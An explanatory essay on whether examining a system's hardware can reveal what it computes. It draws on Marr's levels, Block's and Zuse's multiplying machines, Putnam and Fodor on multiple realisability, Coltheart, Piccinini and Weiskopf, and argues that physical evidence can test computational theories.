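# When examining a system's hardware tells us what it computes

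## Computation, algorithm and hardware

An information-processing system is a physical thing that turns some information into other information. Examples include pocket calculators, computer chips, nervous systems and artificial neural networks. We can describe such a system physically, by saying which wire carries a current or which nerve cell fires. We can also describe only the information, by saying that a calculator multiplied 13 by 12 and showed 156. Philosophers, neuroscientists and engineers have long disagreed about how much the physical description can contribute to the informational one. A device that multiplies two whole numbers is enough to introduce the terms on which this disagreement depends.

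### Two ways to multiply 13 by 12

Suppose a device takes two numbers and shows one as the answer. Given 13 and 12, it shows 156, and given 2 and 3, it shows 6. The *computation* a system carries out is the function from its inputs to its outputs, defined over whatever its internal states stand for. Here the function is multiplication, which the device could carry out by more than one procedure.

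In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* (1995), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that multiplies by repeated addition. It has three registers, M, N and A, each of which stores one number. To multiply 13 by 12, the user puts 13 in M and 12 in N, and the machine sets A, the answer register, to 0. The machine then checks whether N contains 0. If it does, the machine stops. Otherwise, it subtracts 1 from N, adds the contents of M to A, and checks N again. After one pass, N contains 11 and A contains 13. After twelve passes, N contains 0 and the machine stops with the answer, 156, in A.

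Most people learn something quicker at school. They split 12 into 10 and 2, work out 13 × 10 = 130 and 13 × 2 = 26, and add these partial products. The procedure gets simpler still in binary notation, which has only the digits 0 and 1 and in which each place is worth twice the place to its right. Twelve is 1100 in binary (8 + 4), so every partial product is either zero or a shifted copy of 13:

| Digit of 1100, from the right | Amount to add | Running total |
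| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 13 × 4 = 52 | 52 |
| 1 | 13 × 8 = 104 | 156 |

Multiplying by 4 or 8 is easy in binary because it only requires moving the digits two or three places to the left, just as multiplying by 100 in decimal only requires writing two zeros on the end.

The Z1, a mechanical computer that the German engineer Konrad Zuse built in Berlin between 1936 and 1938, multiplied this way. Rojas (2014), in *The Z1*, worked out the steps from Zuse's blueprints. The machine went through the digits of one number from the lowest upwards, adding the other number to a running total whenever it came to a 1 and adding zero whenever it came to a 0. (It shifted the running total to the right, where the table shifts 13 to the left, which comes to the same thing. It also kept its numbers in a binary version of scientific notation and added the exponents separately.)

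An *algorithm* is the sequence of steps by which a system gets from input to output. Repeated addition and partial products are different algorithms for the same computation, but repeated addition needs far more steps when the multiplier is large. To multiply by 1,000, Block's machine needs a thousand additions. The method of partial products needs at most ten, because 1,000 has ten binary digits.

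Either way, something inside the machine has to stand for the numbers. A *representation* is an internal state that stands for something and that the system uses that way. In the repeated-addition machine, the state of register N stands for the number of additions still to do, and the machine uses it to decide when to stop, which it does when N reaches 0. The size of an oil stain that spread a little with each addition would track the count equally well, but it would not be a representation, because nothing in the machine would depend on it.

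How a system represents numbers affects what it can easily do with them. The neuroscientist David Marr gives examples in his book *Vision* (1982). Decimal notation makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of 10 and hard to see whether it is a power of 2, while binary notation reverses this. In Roman numerals even addition is awkward, and multiplication is worse. (Marr applies the word "representation" to the whole notation and calls the string of digits for a particular number a "description". The definition above is about the particular state.)

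Representation can also vary without any user noticing. Block compares two multipliers that accept and display only decimal numbers. One converts its inputs to binary, multiplies, and converts the result back, while the other works in decimal throughout. They give the same answer to every problem, but Block counts them as different devices for the purposes of cognitive science because they run different programs. The Z1 worked like the first multiplier. Its operator entered decimal digits on a panel, and the machine converted them to binary before doing any arithmetic.

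### The same steps in other materials

None of this depends on what the device is made of. The smallest pieces that still process information are called gates. An AND gate gives a 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, and an exclusive-or gate gives a 1 only if its two inputs differ. If both gates receive the same two binary digits, together they add them. The exclusive-or gate supplies the right-hand digit of the sum and the AND gate supplies the carry, so 1 + 1 gives 10, which is two in binary. Such circuits can be chained to add longer numbers if they also handle carries from the column to the right. A partial-products multiplier mainly needs an adder, a way to shift digits and a way to test a digit.

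An AND gate can be made of almost anything. Block's electrical version has two switches in one circuit with an electromagnet. Current flows only when both switches are closed, and the magnet then pulls an output switch shut. A switch operated by an electromagnet is called a relay. Zuse's Z1 used sliding metal plates instead, as *The Design Principles of Konrad Zuse's Mechanical Computers* (Rojas, 2016) describes. A driving plate can push another plate only if a control plate has moved into position to couple them. With two control plates in the path, the push gets through only when both have moved. In a modern chip, transistors do the switching. Block also describes a version in which a leashed cat pulls hard enough to lift a barrier only when it sees two mice, and lifting the barrier gives a third mouse access to cheese. A person with paper can do without gates and follow the table above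 line by line.

The *substrate*, or hardware, is the physical parts and states of a particular system that carry out its information processing, such as plates in particular positions or transistors at particular voltages. *Multiple realisability* is the possibility that physically different systems carry out the same computation or have the same psychological state. Systems that carry out the same computation may or may not use the same algorithm. A relay machine that adds 13 twelve times and a clerk who works out partial products share a computation but not an algorithm. If the relay machine also used partial products, they would share both.

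At some point, explanations in terms of algorithms have to give way to explanations in terms of the substrate. Block puts that point at what he calls primitive processors. We can explain how a multiplier multiplies by describing its program, but explaining how one of its gates works takes electronics, or another science if the gate isn't electronic. The boundary can fall in different places in different machines, since one could, wastefully, build an adder in which every gate was itself a complete computer.

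Rojas observes that Zuse's diagrams for his mechanical computer read much like electrical circuits and that an engineer could build a relay machine from them. Zuse did so when the stress on the metal parts proved too great, finishing the Z3 in 1941. According to Rojas (1996), in *Sixty Years of Computation*, the mechanical computer and the Z3 shared a logical structure and had exactly the same programming model.

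The Z1 and Z3 used different algorithms for division, though. Both found a quotient digit by digit, by subtracting the divisor D from a remainder R. When D was larger than R, the subtraction would leave a negative number. The Z3 tested for this and cancelled the subtraction, then doubled R and subtracted D for the next digit. The Z1 kept the negative number, doubled it and added D. Both methods give the same result, because 2(R − D) + D equals 2R − D. So the change of hardware came with a change of algorithm, although Rojas finds no evident reason for it and thinks the Z1's method is more elegant. The comparison relies on the copy of the Z1 that Zuse built in the 1980s, because bombing destroyed the original in 1943, and Rojas cannot say whether the copy matches it in every respect.

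### Marr's three levels

Marr turned these distinctions into a scheme that many neuroscientists and cognitive scientists still use. He held that completely understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels: what it computes and why, what representations and algorithm it uses, and how its hardware implements them.

Marr's own example is a supermarket cash register. At the top level, which he calls computational theory, the register does addition. He explains why addition is the right operation with rules that shoppers would accept: buying nothing costs nothing; the order of the goods doesn't affect the bill; paying for the goods in two piles costs the same as paying for them in one; and returning an item cancels its price. Those rules define addition. A similar argument works for the multiplying device if it is used to price several copies of one item.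 If a single item costs its marked price, and buying items in two lots costs the same as buying them all at once, then twelve items at 13 each must cost 156. Multiplication is the only function on whole numbers of items that obeys both rules, but the rules don't specify how to calculate the result.

The middle level consists of a representation for the input and output, and an algorithm to get from one to the other. Cash registers usually work in decimal digits, adding from the right and carrying. The bottom level is the physical form that carries out the algorithm. A child who adds two numbers from right to left and carries may be following the same algorithm as the transistors in the register. Marr also mentions a machine built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that plays noughts and crosses by a standard algorithm that cannot lose.

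Marr described the levels as "coupled, but only loosely", meaning that the choice at one level influences the choices at the others but leaves many options open. Hardware makes some algorithms more attractive. A brain has around ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, whereas the digital computers of Marr's day had about as many connections as gates, so methods that do many things at once suit the brain better. In Zuse's machines, the material also influenced the top level, because it affected which function the machine computed for some sums. The Z1 could not handle zero as an intermediate result. Zuse knew this, and Rojas reports that he left the remedy to the Z3 because relays were easier to wire.

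Because computation, algorithm and hardware are only loosely related, Marr began with the problem a system solves. He thought that people would understand an algorithm more readily by studying that problem than by examining the mechanism that runs the algorithm. He compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, since the shape of a feather makes sense only once one understands aerodynamics. He allowed that recordings from nerve cells could help show what kind of representation a brain uses, but he urged extreme caution about such inferences, especially before anyone has a clear idea of what the brain needs to represent.

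Tomaso Poggio, who developed the scheme with Marr, later came to think that the book had separated the levels too much. Their earlier paper, *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, described four "nearly independent" levels, including one at which an algorithm is committed to particular mechanisms. That level is close to what engineers call architecture, the organised set of components, such as memory and processors, on which algorithms run. In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, Poggio (2012) recalls that his work on the fly's visual system, done before he collaborated with Marr, had called for studying every level at the same time. He argues for a return to studying the connections between levels, and for theories of the brain that make testable predictions at every level.

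### The puzzle

Suppose a sealed box multiplies numbers using partial products. It could do so with relays, transistors, or a clerk inside. Relays could also multiply by repeated addition. If the same algorithm can run on different hardware, and the same hardware can run different algorithms, what could opening the box teach us about the algorithm?

Many philosophers in the 1970s thought that detailed knowledge of the brain would not reveal the fundamental nature of mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Neuroscience*, they inferred this from the idea, which they took from Hilary Putnam (1967) and Jerry Fodor (1974), that very different physical systems can have the same mental state. Block accepts that hardware is irrelevant to computational description, and uses the cat and the electromagnet to illustrate this. But on the next page he imagines someone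 trying to discover the program of an alien computer, and says that "only a fool" would pass up the information they could get by opening it.

The rebuilt Z1 gives some support to both attitudes. It stands in a Berlin museum with thousands of its parts in plain view, yet Rojas says that even professional computer scientists find it almost impossible to picture how it works. Zuse had left no account that others could use, and Rojas and Hashagen remark in *The First Computers* that for years Germany had his machines without knowing exactly how they operated. Rojas eventually recovered the algorithms, largely from drawings of the metal parts. But he also had some of Zuse's notes on the timing of the steps and a few sums that Zuse had worked by hand, bit by bit, and he already knew the Z3 well.

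People who study brains, unfamiliar chips or trained neural networks are often in a harder position than Rojas because they have the physical system and its behaviour but no designer's notes. They have to decide whether looking inside is worth the effort. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) describes the problem for trained networks in Marr's terms: researchers want to know which representations a network has learned and which algorithms it runs over them, and neither is apparent from a list of the network's numbers.

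## The argument that hardware is irrelevant

One long-standing view is that examining a system's hardware cannot tell us what it computes, because hardware is irrelevant to a theory of information processing. The argument draws on work by Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor in the 1970s. The psychologist Max Coltheart later stated the conclusion in its strongest form, which goes further than their arguments support.

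### A peg and a coin

Putnam's 1975 essay *Philosophy and our mental life* starts with the old question of whether people consist only of matter or also of something more, such as a soul. Putnam argues that the question rests on false assumptions, and that the real concern behind it is whether our mental life is autonomous. He thinks it is, whatever we consist of. "We could be made of Swiss cheese and it wouldn't matter," he wrote, as quoted in Closer to Truth's *Putnam's Machine Functionalism*.

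Putnam's best-known illustration is a board with two holes, a square one an inch across and a round one an inch in diameter. A solid cube slightly less than an inch across goes through the square hole but not the round one. In principle, a physicist could work this out from the position of every atom in the cube and the board. Putnam thinks this calculation would explain the result badly or not at all, because it would obscure the facts that matter: the cube and the board are rigid, the cube is narrower than the square hole, and the diagonal of its face, about 1.3 inches, is wider than the round hole. The same explanation works for wood, steel or any other rigid material.

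A year earlier, Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, had made a related point about whole sciences. His target was the thesis that every other science reduces to physics. Suppose that economics or psychology has a law of the form S₁ → S₂, meaning that events of kind S₁ bring about events of kind S₂. To reduce this law to physics, one would need three further laws:

- S₁ ↔ P₁ (an event is of kind S₁ if and only if it is of physical kind P₁)
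- S₂ ↔ P₂ (the same for S₂ and P₂)
- P₁ → P₂ (a law of physics)

Philosophers call the two laws with double arrows bridge laws, because each contains terms from both sciences. P₁ and P₂ must pick out kinds that physics has laws about, so not every physical description qualifies. For instance, many events consist of something moving to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, but Fodor assumes that no science has a law about such events.

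Fodor then asks what P₁ would be if S₁ were a monetary exchange, the subject of Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. Some monetary exchanges involve dollar bills, some strings of wampum (shell beads), and others signing a cheque. A physical description that covered them all would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list of alternatives joined by "or", and any law of physics is very unlikely to mention that list. A bridge law would also have to cover every possible kind of money, not just the kinds people have used.

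Fodor granted that each monetary exchange is a physical event, a view he called token physicalism. He thought many people confused it with the much stronger claim that economics reduces to physics. He suspected that psychology stands to neurology as economics stands to physics. In 1974, he saw firm data for at most a very rough correspondence between types of psychological state and types of neurological state, and he thought nervous systems might well achieve the same psychological end by many different means. He also thought it increasingly likely that automata could share an organism's psychology without having neurons.

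Applied to information processing, the argument goes like this:

1. Physically different systems can carry out the same computation or have the same psychological state.
2. A theory of information processing generalises over all the systems that share a computation, an algorithm or a psychological state, whatever they consist of.
3. The physical descriptions of those systems need have nothing in common that a law of physics could mention.
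4. So physical vocabulary cannot capture the theory's generalisations.

Some philosophers of science dispute Putnam's argument about the peg. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, replies that the geometrical explanation is more general and the atomic one more detailed, and that which of them people prefer depends on their interests. This dispute is about what makes a good explanation, and even if Putnam were right, that would give no one a reason to avoid examining a system's hardware.

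### From explanation to evidence

Step 4 supports *explanatory autonomy*, the claim that a theory of information processing can give a full explanation without mentioning the substrate. *Methodological autonomy* is the claim that only behavioural evidence bears on such a theory, which implies that recording from a brain or a chip could never help us decide which algorithm it runs.

Coltheart (2004), in *Brain imaging, connectionism, and cognitive neuropsychology*, stated methodological autonomy plainly. On what he called the "ultra-cognitive-neuropsychological position", no fact about brain activity could confirm or refute a model of how the mind processes information. He compared the brain to a computer and claimed that no amount of knowledge about its hardware would reveal "anything serious about the nature of the software that the computer runs". Coltheart called the position extreme,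 but the philosopher Adina Roskies, who quotes the passage, takes it to be his own view. By 2006, however, he was claiming only that no brain-imaging study had yet helped to decide between two psychological theories.

Getting from step 4 to this position takes another premise:

5. An observation can count for or against a theory only if the theory's own vocabulary can describe it.
6. So no physical observation can count for or against a theory of information processing.

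Roskies (2009), in *Brain-Mind and Structure-Function Relationships*, finds that Coltheart's reasoning includes something close to step 5. As she reconstructs it, a theory of the mind must not mention the brain, so no data about the brain can bear on it. She objects that this makes brain data irrelevant by stipulation.

Fodor's own example shows that step 5 is false. Suppose a king issues new coins with half the silver of the old ones but the same face value. Gresham's law predicts that people will hoard the old coins and spend the new ones. An economist could test this by collecting coins from market stalls and measuring their silver content. The measurement bears on the law because the economist knows how silver affects the value of these particular coins, even though silver content plays no part in a general definition of money and measuring it would be useless in an economy that ran on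 cheques. Putnam's peg example also shows this, since anyone who wants to know whether the geometrical explanation applies to a given peg has to measure it.

Steps 1 to 4 are about what kinds and laws there are, whereas step 6 is about how we can find out which of them apply. This difference is easy to miss. Fodor writes that whether the events covered by a generalisation have anything physical in common is often irrelevant to how well confirmed the generalisation is. That claim is about what the events share, so it is compatible with checking each event by physical means, using a different test for wampum than for silver. Loewer (2009), in *Why is there anything except physics?*, complains that Fodor wavers between an epistemological understanding of autonomy, about how we know things, and a metaphysical one, about what there is.

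Fodor did later attack one use of physical methods. In a 1999 essay for the London Review of Books, he wondered why newspapers and funding bodies cared so much about where in the brain things happen. He wrote that part of understanding a car engine is knowing that the carburettor mixes air into the petrol, but he asked what you would fail to understand about how the engine works if you didn't know where the carburettor was. Brain imaging was expensive, and he thought much of the money was spent on finding locations when researchers had no question that the locations would answer.

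This differs greatly from step 6. In the same essay, Fodor granted that it matters *whether* different mental functions have their own places in the brain. If the brain does different tasks in different places, it may well do them in different ways, which bears on an old dispute over whether all thinking is made from the same ingredients or there are many kinds. So he accepted that a physical finding could bear on a theory of the mind. When a reader objected that imaging could show how cognition depends on the interplay of brain regions, Fodor answered that looking for that was different from mapping what lights up. He compared this to the difference between a scientist with a hypothesis and one who only has a camera.

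Even the carburettor example supports his argument less than it seems to. Graham Kemp, a medical researcher in Liverpool, wrote to the magazine that you learn nothing from the carburettor's location alone, but that it would be useful to discover that it is connected to the inlet port. Jarrett (2008), in *Is the brain irrelevant to psychology?*, reports a similar case from the language researcher Peter Hagoort. People rated a smell as more or less pleasant depending on whether it was labelled "cheese" or "body odour". The ratings alone could not show whether the label changed how people processed the smell or only how they judged it afterwards. Brain imaging showed that the label affected activity in the brain's smell centre, and Hagoort concluded that language acts directly on the olfactory input system. The location of this activity was informative because researchers already had a view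 about what that part of the brain does.

### How common is multiple realisability?

Step 1 holds for simple machines, as the different kinds of AND gate show. It is less clear that animals with different brains often have the same psychological states, which is the case Putnam and Fodor cared about most.

In *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999), the philosophers William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale challenged the argument that hardware is irrelevant. They point out that neuroscientists divide the brain into areas by function as well as anatomy. Neuroscientists also match areas across species, using studies of vision in monkeys, for example, to help map the human brain. Bechtel and Mundale argue that this would be a poor way to study brains if different animals carried out the same psychological functions in very different ways. They also think that philosophers have described minds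 coarsely, counting hunger in a person and hunger in an octopus as the same state, while describing brains so finely that any difference between two brains counts as a different state. When both are described at the same level of detail, many apparent examples of the same mental state arising from different brain states disappear.

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro set a stricter standard in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). In a genuine case of multiple realisation, two things must do the same job in relevantly different ways, and their physical differences must contribute to how they do it. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour do not qualify, because colour has nothing to do with how they remove corks. The standard also rules out some striking examples. In one set of experiments, neuroscientists rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that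 normally processes sound, and the ferrets could still respond to what they saw. However, the rewired tissue developed some of the organisation of normal visual tissue, and the ferrets' vision was worse than normal, so it is not clear that the tissue did the same job or did it in a relevantly different way. Polger and Shapiro conclude that multiple realisation occurs but is much less common than philosophers have assumed.

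Functionalists, who hold that a state is a pain or a belief because of its causes and effects rather than its material, can reply that they never needed many actual cases. A bridge law has to hold for every system that the laws of nature permit. An automaton that shared a person's psychology would not satisfy any neurological description, and Fodor follows Putnam in thinking that if one such automaton is possible, a vast number are. Bechtel and Mundale's doubts are mostly about living things, so they don't count against this reply. But the reply depends on the automaton sharing the person's psychology. A machine that gave the same answers by a different process would be a second way of producing the behaviour, but the sceptics would deny that it was a second realisation of the mental state. Fodor himself considered reduction an empirical question and said that his reasons against it were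 not conclusive.

The outcome matters a good deal for step 4, because the less psychological states vary in their physical basis, the more likely it is that psychological laws can be stated in physical terms. It matters much less for step 6, because multiple realisability concerns how different systems compare, while an investigator usually wants to know about one system or one species. Even if an algorithm could run on many other kinds of hardware, the hardware the investigator is examining is just as informative.

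### Hardware and software

Coltheart's comparison with computers seems to support step 6 without relying on step 5. Someone who knows the exact model of a friend's laptop can't tell from that whether the friend is editing a photograph or playing chess.

But "hardware" could mean only the fixed parts of the machine, as shown in a circuit diagram, or it could also include the states those parts are in. A general-purpose computer can run any program that fits in its memory, so an engineer can learn little from its circuit diagram about which program it is running. The program is stored in memory as a pattern of physical states, such as electrical charges, and an engineer who reads out those states and knows the processor's instruction set can recover the instructions. Coltheart's claim is therefore roughly true if it is about circuit diagrams, but false if it is about a running machine. Recordings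 of brain activity are recordings of states, so the reading that makes his claim roughly true doesn't apply to them.

The comparison also assumes that the system has software separate from its fixed parts, which many devices lack. Zuse built the Z1's procedure for multiplying into its metal plates, and Rojas worked it out largely from drawings of them. General-purpose computers are unusual because engineers designed their fixed parts to leave the choice of program open. Roskies thinks Coltheart is wrong about computers and even more clearly wrong about brains, which are not all-purpose computing devices. Damage to a small area of the brain often disrupts one ability and spares others, which would be surprising if any part of the brain could do anything.

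### The level between algorithm and technology

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn gave a more careful defence of the idea that brain research tells us little about cognition. They were responding to connectionism, a research programme that models the mind with networks of simple units, loosely based on nerve cells, joined by connections of adjustable strength. They thought such networks could not explain why people who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog. This is easy to explain if thoughts are built out of symbols, much as sentences are built out of words, because the same symbols can be put together in either order.

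In "Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture" (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that connectionists could at most explain how the brain implements a system of symbols. They held that only the algorithm and the representations it works on belong to the psychological hypothesis, and that implementation is "irrelevant to the psychological theory". Neural evidence would then bear only on implementation. However, they also assumed that the symbol structures in their theory correspond to physical structures in the brain, and that the way symbols combine corresponds to relations among those physical structures. If the theory implies this, it makes a claim about the brain, and examining the brain is an obvious way to check it.

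In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini (2025) argues that the objection from mere implementation treats behavioural evidence as bearing only on algorithms and representations, and neuroscientific evidence as bearing only on implementation. He thinks this leaves out architecture, the level between algorithms and physical technology that Marr and Poggio had included in an earlier paper. Poggio told Piccinini that Marr left it out of his book partly to keep the framework simple, and partly because a nervous system has only one implementation, and anyone who wants to know its architecture has to study that implementation anyway.

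An ordinary digital computer's architecture consists of logic gates arranged into processors and memory. Engineers have built this architecture from relays, vacuum tubes and several kinds of integrated circuit. It does not depend on any particular technology, but the technology must provide working gates in the right arrangement. Piccinini gives a second example, general-purpose analog computers, which solve equations using continuously varying quantities instead of digits. These use components called integrators to keep a running total of a changing quantity. A ball rotating on a disc can serve as an integrator, and so can an electronic amplifier, but a machine without integrators cannot be a general-purpose analog computer.

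He answers Fodor and Pylyshyn by arguing that hardware limits which architectures a system can have, and that the architecture limits which algorithms the system can run and which representations it can use. A discovery about hardware can therefore rule out a claim about algorithms. This is easy to miss because "implementation" can mean either that an architecture runs an algorithm or that a physical technology makes up an architecture. Many technologies can make up the same architecture, but it doesn't follow that any technology in any arrangement does.

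Suppose someone opens the sealed multiplier from the previous section and finds no adder, only a large table of stored answers with a wire leading to each one from the matching pair of inputs. The box is not using repeated addition or partial products, since both require adding, and nobody needs a physical theory of multiplication to conclude this. The case is less clear if the box has an adder but nothing that shifts digits to the left. The method of partial products needs shifted copies of 13, but adding a binary number to itself also shifts its digits one place to the left (13 + 13 = 26, so 1101 becomes 11010). An investigator who ruled out partial products because there was no shifter would be making a mistake. Ruling out an algorithm requires showing that no combination of the parts can perform an operation it needs, which is harder than showing that no single part performs it.

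Piccinini's argument is compatible with the same computation running on different materials. He thinks neural computation depends on features such as the frequency and timing of signals, which could in principle occur in another medium. He uses this as a reason to say that brains compute.

### The case against a digital language of thought

Piccinini attacks the language of thought hypothesis that Fodor and Pylyshyn defended. It holds that at least some thinking uses internal representations structured like sentences. The version that Fodor made famous, which Piccinini calls Classical, differs from others in claiming that these representations are digital, meaning that they are strings of digits. A digit in this sense is a state that belongs to one of a finite number of types. The system must be able to tell the types apart reliably, and the digits in a string must have a clear order. Printed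 letters in a word meet these conditions.

He separates three strengths of the Classical hypothesis and asks what each would require of the brain.

| Version | How the brain thinks | What the brain must contain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | By digital computation over sentence-like strings | Components whose states work as digits and can form ordered strings |
| Moderate | With special-purpose digital processors and a separate digital memory | All of that, plus memory locations and parts that keep track of what is stored in them |
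| Strong | By running programs stored in memory | All of that, plus parts that decode instructions and select the next one |

Piccinini argues that the brain lacks even what the weak version needs. Most nerve cells communicate by spikes, brief electrical pulses that either occur or don't. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts treated spikes as digital in a model of the brain, and Piccinini thinks this model probably did more than any other work to inspire the Classical hypothesis. But spikes affect the rest of the brain mostly through how often and when they occur, and both vary by degrees. Spikes also don't arrive in fixed time slots, and different cells aren't synchronised precisely enough to say which spike belongs at which place in a string. In the 1990s, some neuroscientists looked for repeated groups of three or four precisely timed spikes, which could in principle have served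 as a code, but the groups they found turned out to be statistical artefacts.

The moderate and strong versions also need a memory that is separate from the processors. In the brain, the same populations of cells process information, store it and learn, through the same connections. Piccinini knows of no neural memory that can store any item at any location and retrieve it by its address. A few researchers have suggested that individual nerve cells contain a digital memory in molecules of RNA. RNA does have a digital structure, and the neuroscientist Hessameddin Akhlaghpour showed in 2022 that operations on RNA similar to those in living cells could in principle carry out any digital computation. Piccinini answers that this is possible but that there is no evidence for it. He adds that such a computer would have to turn its results into spikes, which aren't digital, before they could affect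 thought or behaviour. This second answer is weaker, because a digital music player also has to turn its results into a continuous signal for the loudspeaker, and its internal processing is still digital. But if spikes aren't digital, any digital processing would be confined to the inside of single cells, and Piccinini thinks nearly all the evidence indicates that signals between large groups of cells carry our thoughts.

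He concludes that the evidence rules out all three versions of the Classical hypothesis, but he does not reject the language of thought altogether. People can understand and produce sentences, many report an inner voice, and some of their brain activity mirrors part of the structure of language. He takes this to support a modest version in which some neural representations are sentence-like but not digital. Large language models help his case because they process language well using continuously varying values. This weakens the argument that only a Classical system could do so, although it doesn't show how brains process language.

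Behavioural evidence had not settled the choice between the Classical hypothesis and its rivals, because systems that work very differently inside can behave the same way. Piccinini's conclusion depends on physical evidence about nerve cells, yet it counts against a hypothesis about representations and algorithms. If he is even partly right, step 6 is false.

### Could a brain run a virtual machine?

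Two anonymous readers of Piccinini's essay made almost the same objection. Even if nerve cells are as graded and noisy as he says, they might be organised so that together they behave as a digital machine. Similarly, a modern phone can run an old console's games without containing any of the console's chips, because a program simulates the console's steps. Computer scientists call the simulated console a virtual machine. Someone who failed to find the console's processor in the phone would be wrong to conclude that the phone was not running the console's games. Fodor and Pylyshyn had also appealed to virtual machines when they argued that implementation was irrelevant to psychology.

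Piccinini replies that virtual machines of this kind need a digital computer to run on. The phone stores a digital description of the console in its memory, fetches parts of it by their addresses and executes them in order. A brain would need the same equipment to run a virtual machine in this way, and the dispute is about whether it has that equipment. He therefore thinks the objection is circular.

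This is a good answer to the comparison with the phone, but one reader suggested something broader, that the continuous activity of many cells might be organised so that its higher-level states match the discrete states of a symbol-processing machine. That doesn't require a digital computer underneath. In digital computers too, the voltage in a transistor varies continuously, and engineers design the circuit to treat one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1.

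Piccinini also responds to this broader suggestion elsewhere in the essay. He accepts that many physical states, including the activity of groups of nerve cells, could in principle serve as digits. He mentions a 2020 mathematical model by Christos Papadimitriou and colleagues in which groups of idealised spiking cells can carry out any digital computation. But he argues that turning continuous states into reliable digits takes a great deal of regimentation. Computer engineers achieve it with precisely placed components, accurate clocks and elaborate control systems, and this leaves a physical signature that investigators could look for. He sees no evidence of such a signature in nervous systems. The available evidence suggests that the activity of large groups of cells remains graded, like that of the single cells in them.

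He allows one possible exception. When people memorise a list of instructions and follow it step by step, he thinks some neural systems may approximate digital computation at a coarse level. For example, a clerk who multiplies 13 by 12 on paper writes down digits and follows a rule for each, even though the cells in the clerk's brain fire at graded rates. So a system with graded parts can follow a digital algorithm at least some of the time. Defenders of the Classical hypothesis need to show much more than this, because they think digital processing explains ordinary thought, including the thought of people who have never learned to calculate.

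The two sides also disagree about what to infer from the lack of evidence for digital processing in the brain. Another reader pointed out that the methods of neuroscience may be too weak to find a Classical architecture even where one exists, and cited a study by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording in which standard methods failed to recover the known organisation of a simple microprocessor. Piccinini answers that an earlier team did reverse-engineer the same chip by tracing its circuitry in finer detail, and that nobody should believe in a hidden architecture without positive evidence for it. His opponents may think that people's speech and reasoning already provide such evidence, but he disagrees because he thinks other architectures can produce the same behaviour.

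The virtual machine reply makes it harder to infer the algorithms of thought from the properties of single nerve cells. But it doesn't restore methodological autonomy, because recordings from large groups of cells could help to show whether those groups are organised as a digital machine.

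## Theories about physical properties and methods that touch the physical system

An economist can test Gresham's law by measuring the silver in coins, even though the law isn't about silver. Physical measurements can test theories of information processing in the same way. This is easy to miss because the word "physical" can describe either a theory or a method.

What makes a theory physical is the subject of its generalisations. A *physical theory of the system* has generalisations about things like voltages, ion channels or blood flow. A computational theory has generalisations about representations, algorithms and the functions that systems compute. What makes a method physical is what it touches. A *physical method* records from the substrate or alters it, while a behavioural method only supplies inputs and observes outputs. Either type of theory can draw on either type of evidence:

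| | Evidence from behaviour | Evidence from inside the system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Theory in computational terms** | People find lists of similar-sounding words harder to recall, which suggests that they store the words by sound | Brain scans help to show whether people classify things by comparing them with a typical case or with remembered examples |
| **Theory in physical terms** | People can match almost any coloured light with a mixture of three others, which suggests that the eye has three kinds of colour-sensitive cell | Recordings from a single nerve fibre show that its pulses are all the same size |

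The word lists come from research on working memory, which holds information for a few seconds while people use it. In *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models*, the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf describes experiments in which people found the similar-sounding words "man, cat, map, cab, can" harder to recall in order than "pit, day, cow, sup, pen". Words with similar meanings caused no such difficulty.

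The brain scans come from a 2013 experiment by Mack, Preston and Love, which Weiskopf discusses in *Reductive Explanation Between Psychology and Neuroscience*. In prototype models, people decide whether something is a bird by comparing it with a stored summary of what birds are like, while in exemplar models they compare it with particular birds they remember. Both kinds of model fitted people's answers equally well. Each also gives a figure for how closely a new item matches what the person has stored, so the researchers checked which model's figures corresponded to the patterns of brain activity in the scans. Many participants seemed to use exemplars, and a substantial minority used prototypes or a mixture. Neither model contains any generalisations about blood flow, which the scanner measured.

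The nerve recordings belong in two cells of the table because they supported both a physical theory and a claim about representation. William Bechtel's *The Epistemology of Evidence in Cognitive Neuroscience* recounts how Edgar Adrian and Yngve Zotterman cut away a muscle in 1926 until only one sensory ending was left. The pulses from that ending were all the same size and travelled at the same speed, which is a physical finding. When the researchers hung a heavier weight on the muscle, the pulses came more often, which suggested that the nerve represented the stretch by its rate of firing.

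A method can be physical even if the investigator looks only at a system's answers. Some early Intel 386 processors multiplied 32-bit numbers incorrectly at particular temperatures, voltages and clock speeds, according to Ken Shirriff's *Intel's $475 million error* (2024). An engineer who heats such a chip to provoke the errors is using a physical method, because heating alters the substrate.

### Weiskopf's two kinds of autonomy

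Weiskopf accepts explanatory autonomy and rejects methodological autonomy. He thinks a good enough model of memory, stated in terms of stores, codes and control processes, can fully explain why people remember some lists better than others. He also defends what he calls taxonomic autonomy, the view that psychology may divide up the mind in ways that don't match how neuroscience divides up the brain. For example, psychologists could distinguish a person's beliefs from their desires whether these were in two separate memory stores or in one store with a label on each item.

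Weiskopf adds that neither kind of autonomy limits what can count as evidence. Introspection, behaviour, brain recordings and the effects of brain damage could all support or undermine a psychological model. In a blog post, *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology*, he describes methodological autonomy as the view that psychology has a privileged set of methods and sources of evidence. (This is slightly broader than the version that allows only behavioural evidence.) He thinks the behaviourists were wrong to hold this view, and that cognitive psychologists who hold it now are just as wrong.

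The repeated-addition multiplier shows how one kind of autonomy can hold without the other. It takes longer to multiply 13 by 1,000 than by 12 because it has to do a thousand additions instead of twelve. Someone could discover this by timing the machine or by attaching a probe to register N and watching it count down. The explanation would be the same either way, and the probe would not be part of it.

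### Are psychological explanations unfinished?

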